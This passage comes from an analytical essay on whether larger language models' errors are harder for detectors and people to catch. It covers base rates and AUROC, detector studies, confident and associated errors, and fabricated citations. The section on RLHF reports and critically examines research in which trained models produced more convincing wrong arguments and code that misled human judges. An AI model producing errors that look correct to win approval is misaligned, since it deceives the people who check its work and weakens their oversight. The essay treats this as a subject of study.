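Suppose a detector catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct answers. If a small model gets 500 of 1,000 answers wrong, the detector catches 400 errors and flags 25 correct answers, so its precision is 94%. If a large model gets only 50 of 1,000 wrong, the detector catches 40 errors and flags about 48 correct answers, so its precision falls to 46%, even though it is just as good at telling right answers from wrong ones.

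The area under the whole precision-recall curve (AUC-PR) falls too. The table compares it with AUROC, the measure that Tan and colleagues used for their detectors (0.5 is no better than chance). Both are calculated by assuming that T = F^0.0745 at every threshold, which gives a smooth ROC curve through the same point (T = 80%, F = 5%).

| Base rate of errors | Precision when T = 80%, F = 5% | AUC-PR | AUC-PR of random flagging | AUROC |
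|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| 5% | 46% | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.93 |

AUC-PR is known to depend on the base rate, the share of cases that are positive, which here are the errors. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, point out that a random classifier's AUC-PR equals the base rate. In their example, precision drops from 0.6 to 0.33 when positives become rarer, although T and F stay the same. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove formulas for both areas. AUROC is 1 minus the average of F over thresholds set at the scores of the positive cases, so the base rate has no effect on it. The formula for AUC-PR includes the base rate.

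Low precision is still a practical problem. Someone who checks every flagged answer from the large model will find that more than half are correct, and may stop checking. But precision is low because the large model makes few errors. Only 10 of them get past the detector, compared with 100 from the small model.

The base rate could also have affected the detectors' training. With the same number of answers, a model that is wrong 5% of the time gives its detector a tenth as many errors to learn from as one that is wrong half the time. The larger models' detectors may have been worse simply for this reason. Hron and colleagues acknowledge that the imbalance between right and wrong answers strongly affected their detectors' performance, and that they adjusted for it only by using precision-recall curves.

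### What would show a real loss

A fair test would give each detector equal numbers of right and wrong answers in both training and testing, then compare AUROC, or the share of errors caught at a fixed false-alarm rate, across model sizes. If detectors still did worse on the largest model, its errors would be harder to tell from its correct answers.

Hron and colleagues could do part of this with the results they already have. Each point on a precision-recall curve, together with the base rate, gives the rate of false alarms:

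F = T × r/(1 − r) × (1 − precision)/precision

For the large model in the example, this is 0.8 × (0.05/0.95) × (0.54/0.46), or about 5%, as it should be. Applying the formula to the published curves would show how much of the drop in AUC-PR remains after removing the effect of the base rate, though it wouldn't correct for the imbalance in training. Until someone does this, we can't tell from the experiment whether detectability fell, because AUC-PR would have fallen even if detectability had not.

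The same problem can make a weak detector look useful. *Consistency Is the Key* (2025) tested a detector on three Phi-3 models and found similar AUC-PR at each size. On one set of questions, the detector scored 0.69 on the smallest model. That model got 65% of the questions wrong, so random flagging would have scored about 0.65.

### Do larger models judge their own answers better?

Hron and colleagues summarise *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) as finding that models could mostly predict whether they would answer a multiple-choice question correctly, except on rare or unfamiliar material. The predictions were well calibrated, meaning that a model was right about 70% of the time when it gave itself a 70% chance. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) cites this work as finding that calibration improves with scale.

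But good calibration doesn't guarantee good detection. A model that gets 70% of questions right and reports 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use its confidence to pick out the wrong answers. AUROC measures more directly how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and several recent papers report it for models of different sizes.

In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026), seven of eight detectors did better on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model than on one with 0.6 billion. AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.60 for a detector based on the model's own answer probabilities, and from 0.59 to 0.67 for the best detector. It fell from 0.57 to 0.50 for the eighth. None of these scores is high, but most rose with model size, whereas Hron and colleagues' AUC-PR fell.

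*DRIFT* (2026) covers larger models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. As model size increased, the AUROC of its detector stayed about the same on one set of questions and rose on the other. On the second set, the largest model also scored 12.7 points higher than the smallest on a measure of accuracy after discarding the most suspicious answers. That difference is less informative than the AUROC results, because the larger model had more correct answers to begin with.

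Detectors may find almost no signal of hallucination in very small models. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found no usable signal in the internal activity of three models with roughly 400 million parameters or fewer. Most of the model sizes Hron and colleagues tested are in this range, although they trained their models and detectors very differently.

The main exception is *HalluScan* (2026), where average AUROC was 0.58 for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.50 for one with 3 billion. The comparison covers only these two small models, and the averages combine many subjects and detectors, some of which barely worked. The result is a reason not to expect every detector to do better on larger models, but it isn't strong evidence that detectors generally do worse on them.

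A detector may not need to grow with the model it checks. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) used a separate model to read the text and detected errors from that model's internal activity. Varying the separate model's size by a factor of up to 18 changed the main score by only 2.3 percentage points.

### Errors later in a long answer

Most of these experiments use short answers, but Chakrabarti studied long ones and argues that larger models are less reliable because their errors build on one another. In one test, LongFact++, models wrote about 401 topics. A Claude model split each response into factual claims and used web searches to label each one as supported or unsupported.

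Chakrabarti reports the error rate at the start of a response and its relative rise by the end. For the Qwen3 family, the table also includes the approximate error rate at the end, calculated by multiplying these two figures. It is approximate because the figures come from different statistical fits.

| Model | Errors at the start | Relative rise | Errors at the end | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
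| 0.6B | 63.0% | 13.9% | about 72% | 9 |
| 1.7B | 38.3% | 48.5% | about 57% | 19 |
| 4B | 26.5% | 86.6% | about 49% | 23 |
| 8B | 21.2% | 96.6% | about 42% | 20 |
| 14B | 18.7% | 82.1% | about 34% | 15 |
| 32B | 11.1% | 152.8% | about 28% | 17 |

The relative rise in error rate over a response is about 11 times greater in the largest model than in the smallest. But the largest model is wrong far less often at the end of a response, about 28% of the time compared with 72%, and the rise in percentage points is highest in the 4B model. Dividing by a smaller starting rate explains only part of the larger relative rise, because the odds of an error also grow more in the largest model, about 3.1-fold over a response compared with 1.5-fold in the smallest. Most of that difference is present by 4B, where the odds grow about 2.7-fold.

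Larger models seem to lose more of their initial accuracy as they write, but that doesn't make them less reliable overall. On a second test, with biographies, the same calculation gives error rates at the end of a response of about 99% for the smallest model and 45% for the largest. The difference was much smaller for people and things that users had asked chatbots about, with rates of about 92% for the smallest model and 85% for the largest.

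Errors also tend to follow one another. In responses that contained both supported and unsupported claims, Chakrabarti found that the 0.6B model's claims were unsupported 80% of the time after another unsupported claim and 74% of the time after a supported one. For the 8B model, the figures were 50% and 29%. Errors in the larger model depended more on whether the previous claim was unsupported, but they were less common after either kind of claim.

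These follow-on errors may be harder to detect. Chakrabarti checked this with semantic entropy, which is higher when repeated answers differ more in meaning.

| Model | Semantic entropy, first error | Semantic entropy, follow-on errors | First errors | Follow-on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | 763 | 4,588 |
| 1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | 737 | 2,754 |
| 4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | 708 | 2,110 |
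| 8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | 650 | 1,448 |

Semantic entropy is about 30% lower for follow-on errors than for first errors at every model size. It is also generally lower for both kinds of error in larger models, which might make their errors harder to detect. We would need the scores for correct claims to know, because if those fell just as much, the detector would separate right from wrong claims as well as before. However, follow-on errors fall from 86% of the errors in the table to 69% as models get larger, so a larger share are first errors, which semantic entropy flags more strongly.

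Chakrabarti also argues mathematically that detectors based only on a model's own probabilities must miss part of the problem. The argument compares the probability p that the model gives a word with the probability q that a stronger model gives it. If δ = log p − log q, then:

average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ

Chakrabarti calls the variance "risk" and notes that it depends on q, which the first model can't observe. But the average of δ depends on q too, so the formula alone doesn't show that one part is visible and the other hidden. A detector can work without computing either quantity, as long as its score tends to be higher for errors. The measurements are better evidence for this distinction between visible and hidden parts. A model's uncertainty jumped at the first error and mostly subsided within one token (a word or part of a word), while its disagreement with the stronger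 model took several tokens to fade.

A detector could use that disagreement directly. When Chakrabarti compared models with a stronger one, the resulting signal separated unsupported from supported text with an AUROC of 0.68 for the smallest model and 0.71 for the other three. These scores are modest, but they didn't fall as model size increased. Chakrabarti did not compare detectors head to head, so it is still unclear how much harder follow-on errors are to catch.

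### Confident errors on questions a model can answer

Detectors based on uncertainty fail when a model is confidently wrong. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) showed in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* that this can happen even on questions the model can answer correctly. They selected questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, then asked them again within different prompts. One prompt was in the voice of a child asking for help with a school project. Another, with deliberate spelling mistakes, described two students taking a test on which guessing was better than leaving a blank.

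Some answers then became wrong. The researchers measured the model's certainty in three ways, including semantic entropy, and for each measure chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. They used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the base rate did not affect the threshold. Between 10% and 40% of the errors still scored above the threshold, so a detector using it would have passed them as correct.

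These errors recurred across prompts more often than chance would predict. Of the trivia questions that one Mistral model got confidently wrong under at least one of two prompts, it got 28% confidently wrong under both, compared with 5% for random sets of errors of the same size. Training a model to follow instructions also seems to raise the certainty of its errors. About a fifth of the basic Mistral model's errors had a certainty of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-trained version's errors had a certainty of at least 0.9.

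The evidence on model size is more limited. Simhi and colleagues compared Gemma 2 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters and found that the larger one was about as certain of its errors as the smaller one, or slightly more certain. They suggest that the problem may grow with scale. Two sizes can't establish a trend, and if the larger model was also more certain of its correct answers, its errors may have been no harder to detect.

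Simhi and colleagues also built a method that uses a probe of the model's internal activity, and it handled these confident errors better than existing methods did. *HACK* (2025), a follow-up, found that some methods for reducing hallucinations work well on average but fail disproportionately on such errors.

### Errors that come from learned associations

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest parallel to a critical lure. A model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it has learned a strong link between the two. It may also say that an unknown Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, without having learned anything about her. Both answers could sound plausible to a reader.

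Cheang and colleagues separated the two kinds of error by stopping the model from using the words that named the subject and measuring how much its predictions changed. They called an error associated if the predictions changed more than they did on average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. They then tested detectors on equal numbers of correct answers and errors. The table gives the detectors' AUROC for Llama 3 8B.

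| What the detector uses | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activity at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Internal activity just before the answer | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The detectors caught unassociated errors well but did little better than chance on many associated ones. Results for a Mistral model were similar. Teaching Llama to decline questions also worked less well for associated errors. After training on examples of each kind, it declined 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors but only 33% of those that had led to associated ones.

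Part of the difference comes from the definition, since errors counted as associated only if they relied on the subject as heavily as correct answers usually do. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for the attention measurements. But the two kinds of error also differed in other measurements of internal activity, and a detector that used only the answer's probability showed the same gap.

The frequency of each kind of error depended on how well known the subject was, measured by visits to its Wikipedia page.

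| Llama 3 8B | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least popular subjects | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Most popular subjects | 52% | 14% | 34% |

The total error rate is about half as high for popular subjects, but associated errors are 14 times as common. As with critical lures in older children and adults, more knowledge goes with more associated errors, which also make up a larger share of all errors.

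This change in the mix of errors could make them harder to detect as a group, whatever the base rate. Associated errors make up about 1% of all errors on the least popular subjects and 29% on the most popular. If the probability detector's score for each kind of error stayed as it is in the table, its AUROC for all errors together would fall from about 0.86 on the least popular subjects to 0.75 on the most popular.

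But this comparison is between topics within one model. Smith and colleagues' results on scholarly references suggest that making a model larger has some of the same effect as making a topic more common, so larger models might start making associated errors about topics that smaller models have no information about. They might also correct many of the associated errors that smaller models make about famous people. Tan and colleagues found that self-consistent errors, which detectors also handle poorly, make up a larger share of larger models' errors. If hard-to-detect errors came to make up most of the errors, overall AUROC should fall, but most of the recent comparisons, which go up to 32 billion parameters, don't show a fall.

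## Are larger models' errors harder for people to notice?

Larger models' errors may be harder for people to notice, but the experiments don't settle it. People accept many wrong answers from language models, and training can make the same wrong answer more convincing. Neither result shows that people miss a larger share of a larger model's errors.

People can miss an error because it is close to the truth, because the model words it fluently and confidently, because the question is too hard for them to judge, or because the model is so seldom wrong that they stop checking. Any of these factors could change as models get larger, and most studies vary several at once.

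### Wrong answers in place of no answer

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models: ten from OpenAI's GPT family, ten from Meta's LLaMA family and twelve from BigScience's BLOOM family. The models had five kinds of task:

- adding numbers of up to 100 digits
- unscrambling anagrams of 3 to 20 letters
- naming the largest city within a given distance of another city
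- answering multiple-choice science questions, from basic to graduate level
- transforming information, such as moving the times in a conference schedule

Zhou and colleagues asked each question in 15 wordings and sorted about 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant answers include abstentions and output that nobody could interpret as an answer, which was common in the early models. Avoidance fell sharply from the smallest GPT-3 to the later GPT-3 models, and GPT-4 avoided almost no questions. Wrong answers replaced much of the avoidance. The researchers describe these errors as seemingly plausible, but they did not measure plausibility.

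OpenAI changed both size and training between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so comparing those models can't separate the effects of the two. Zhou and colleagues therefore also compared models by the computation used to train them, and looked separately at models that were only pretrained and models that were trained further. Among the pretrained-only models, larger ones gave more correct answers but also considerably more wrong ones. Among the models trained further, wrong answers did not become less common as size increased.

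In nine pairs of models, six from BLOOM and three from Llama 2, both models are the same size but only one had later training. The models with later training avoided far fewer questions and gave many more wrong answers. Only the Llama 2 pairs involve human feedback, because BLOOM's later training used a mixture of example tasks.

A rise in the number of sensible-looking wrong answers is closer to the human pattern than a rise in their share alone. But these models are old, and some newer ones, such as Gemini 4 Carbon, decline to answer much more often. Zhou and colleagues also collected dozens of similar failures from models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these anecdotes don't show how often such failures occur.

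### How often people accepted the wrong answers

In a second part of the study, people recruited online, mostly non-experts, marked models' outputs as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. The article's main text does not specify whether they could look anything up. That matters for a question about the largest city near Toronto, because they could check the answer on a map.

According to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers*, the volunteers typically judged 10% to 40% of wrong answers to be correct. Zhou and colleagues found low rates of this mistake only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams, whose answers are simple to verify. In the other tasks, the rates were higher even for easy questions. People recognised the hard questions as hard, but they did not reject more of the answers to them, even though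 more of those answers were wrong.

The article reports these mistakes by question difficulty, not by model size. It therefore shows that people check answers poorly across much of the difficulty range, but it doesn't show that larger models' errors are harder to spot. In a hypothetical example, a small model gives 20 wrong answers and 60 non-answers, while a large one gives 40 wrong answers. If people accept 30% of wrong answers from either model, they miss 6 of the small model's errors and 12 of the large one's, even though the large model's errors are no more convincing.

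Nor does the human test isolate difficulty completely. Harder questions may also draw different kinds of wrong answer, with different wording.

### Training a model to win approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people are likely to prefer. Developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. If people prefer a convincing wrong answer to an unconvincing right one, RLHF may reward the wrong answer.

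Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two models of about 7 billion parameters, one for questions about long stories and one for programming. For the stories, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. They could see the story (about 5,000 tokens on average) and the model's argument for its choice. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. No one in either group knew whether an answer came from before or after RLHF training.

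| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All judgements that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models became hardly any more accurate. After one version of the training, the readers did worse than chance.

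The first column of results tests wording well because it includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each story question had two options, so the model must have chosen the same wrong one both times. The question's difficulty and the answer's closeness to the truth therefore stayed the same, and only the argument changed. Effort did not fall either. Readers used the full three minutes in both cases, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs.

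Before the training, the model's arguments often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterward, they were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. One program written after the training passed every test that a student wrote for it but only 27% of the official tests. The program from before the training passed 58% of the official tests, but its errors were easier to notice. A model's output can evidently become less correct while its errors become harder to notice.

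It is much less certain that ordinary RLHF has this effect. In the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the paper's code and found that the training had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model never saw the stories. These conditions give a model little opportunity to learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound right.

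When they reran one of the two story experiments with a newer model and full stories, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. They also found that the training had cut off roughly a third of the programming problems. A tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, which is harder for people to read.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human tests, so the original readers' mistakes are still evidence that presentation can hide an error. They are weak evidence that standard training makes models present errors this way, and they don't show whether model size matters, because Wen and colleagues kept it fixed. Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding models for being correct instead of for seeming correct, and those models misled people far less often.

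### Errors by weaker and stronger models

*Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* sorted 928 wrong responses from seven models by cause. All the cases involved gastrointestinal symptoms. Each percentage is a share of one model's errors. For the two weaker models, the last column gives the largest share that could remain after subtracting the other two causes.

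| Model | Lacked knowledge | Ignored key clues | Misinterpreted key clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 32.3% | 54.8% | at most 12.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.3% | 56.0% | at most 24.7% |
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 72.9% | 18.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 55.6% | 38.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 39.1% | 54.7% |

The stronger models' errors almost never came from a simple lack of knowledge. A diagnosis that discusses the right symptoms but misinterprets them is probably harder to reject than one that shows no knowledge of the disease. The researchers classified the errors but did not test whether other doctors would notice them.

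Some support for this comes from errors that researchers planted. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) directly varied the kind of error in a chain of reasoning. Readers and language models acting as checkers both found a missing premise harder to spot than a contradiction or a fabrication. A missing premise adds no false statement for them to notice.

Wording also affects judgement outside Wen and colleagues' experiment. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which people misjudged which questions models could answer correctly, and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the models' stated confidence matched their accuracy. A larger model's errors could therefore be easier to notice if its wording reflected its real uncertainty, even if it wrote just as fluently.

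More capable models do not always sound more human, either. In *Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026), readers scored texts by how machine-like they seemed. GPT-4 had the most human-like score, 0.20, but Mistral 7B (0.44) seemed slightly more human than the newer GPT-4o (0.47). Readers were guessing who wrote the text, and a person can recognize a machine's writing and still believe its mistakes.

Readers are less able to check the substance of difficult work. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) reports that as tasks became denser, evaluators relied more on surface features and let well-written errors pass. The researchers also changed the scoring forms between rounds, so difficulty may not be the only cause. Even experts may not be the best checkers of some specialised material. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) reports that models were sometimes better than human experts at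 finding flaws, especially in a set of medical questions.

Seeing a model's wrong answers does not always make people less accurate. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Showing them the model's two best answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions the model had got right. On the 76 it had got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. The researchers interpret the difference as overreliance, but accuracy on the 76 questions did not fall.

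Two smaller results concern whether people sense errors at all. *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) recorded the brain activity of 27 people as they read. Their responses to hallucinated words differed from their responses to other words only when they recognised the error, so there was no sign that their brains registered errors they didn't consciously notice. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant relation between the hallucinations people perceived and those really present, and concluded that people could not detect them. The estimate is too imprecise to support that conclusion, because the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.25 to about 10, and the participants might have been quite good at detecting hallucinations.

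### When errors become rare

In May 2026, Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) suggested that people might stop fact-checking if AI became accurate enough. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out when that would be reasonable. Suppose a fraction q of a model's drafts contain an error, and finding one takes κ minutes on average. Repairing it takes R minutes, and missing it costs c minutes later. A worker who minimises total time should check each draft for

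κ ln(q/q†) minutes, where q† = κ/(c − R)

If q is below q†, checking isn't worth the time. With Lijo's example values (κ = 5, R = 10, c = 600), q† is about 0.85%, and the formula gives these results:

| Drafts with an error | Checking time per draft | Errors in 1,000 drafts | Errors missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 100 | 8.5 | 8% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 20 | 8.5 | 42% |
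| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 10 | 8.5 | 85% |
| 0.5% | none | 5 | 5 | 100% |

As the model improves, people miss a growing share of its errors, but the number they miss rises only if they overestimate the model. Someone who believes that a model with a 10% error rate errs 1% of the time will check each draft for 0.8 minutes and miss about 85 errors in 1,000 drafts, compared with 8.5 if they knew the true rate.

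Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked figures in AI-written briefs against company filings. When told that the drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures per brief than when told the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. The experiment isolates the effect of being told that errors are rare, but it did not test human reviewers.

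People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if the targets themselves don't change. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) varied how often targets appeared. Miss rates rose as targets became rarer, and in one experiment people missed more than half of them when they made up 10% of items. Combining several people's judgements usually helped, but at 10% it increased the misses because most individuals were already wrong. The targets were not language-model errors, so the size of the effect may differ for someone checking a chatbot.

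*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites earlier research which found that people lower their opinion of a model's accuracy more after it gets an easy question wrong than after it gets a hard one wrong. People might therefore keep trusting a model that failed only on hard questions, and check its answers less, for longer than its error rate would justify.

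### Fabricated references that passed peer review

Expert reviewers at several leading conferences have missed fabricated references in papers that were then published. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection tools, scanned 4,841 of the papers accepted by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that GPTZero found 100 fabricated citations in 53 of them. Three to five expert reviewers had assessed each paper.

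In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe examined papers from three computational-linguistics conferences and their workshops in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers cited at least one work that does not exist, and half of these came from the most recent conference. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 30 fabricated references in 14 papers. One reference gave the title and venue of a real paper but the wrong authors, all of them prominent in the field. Smith and colleagues found the same mixture of real and false details in references from mid-sized models.

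These cases show that several experts can miss the same fabrication, but not how often experts miss them, because nobody counted the fabrications that reviewers caught. The recent increase could come from more authors using AI rather than from better disguised errors. Reviewers may also not have looked up the references at all, in which case it hardly mattered how close the fabrications were to the truth.

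### Spotting another person's false memory

Roediger and McDermott's results suggest that a listener who believed only the words the students were sure of would reject nearly every random error but accept more than half of the critical lures. This is a calculation from the students' confidence ratings, not a test of listeners, who might also notice hesitation or ask for details.

*AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) argues that confidence is a better guide to accuracy in people than in AI, because people who are confidently wrong lose reputation. That risk discourages lying and bluffing but offers little protection against false memories, because someone who sincerely remembers hearing *chair* will risk their reputation on it as readily as on *table*.

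Adults' false memories might still be easier to tell from their true ones than young children's, because confidence was a more reliable sign of accuracy in older participants in the DRM experiment with pictures. A listener would then hear more false memories from an adult, but could better judge which were false by how confident the adult sounded.
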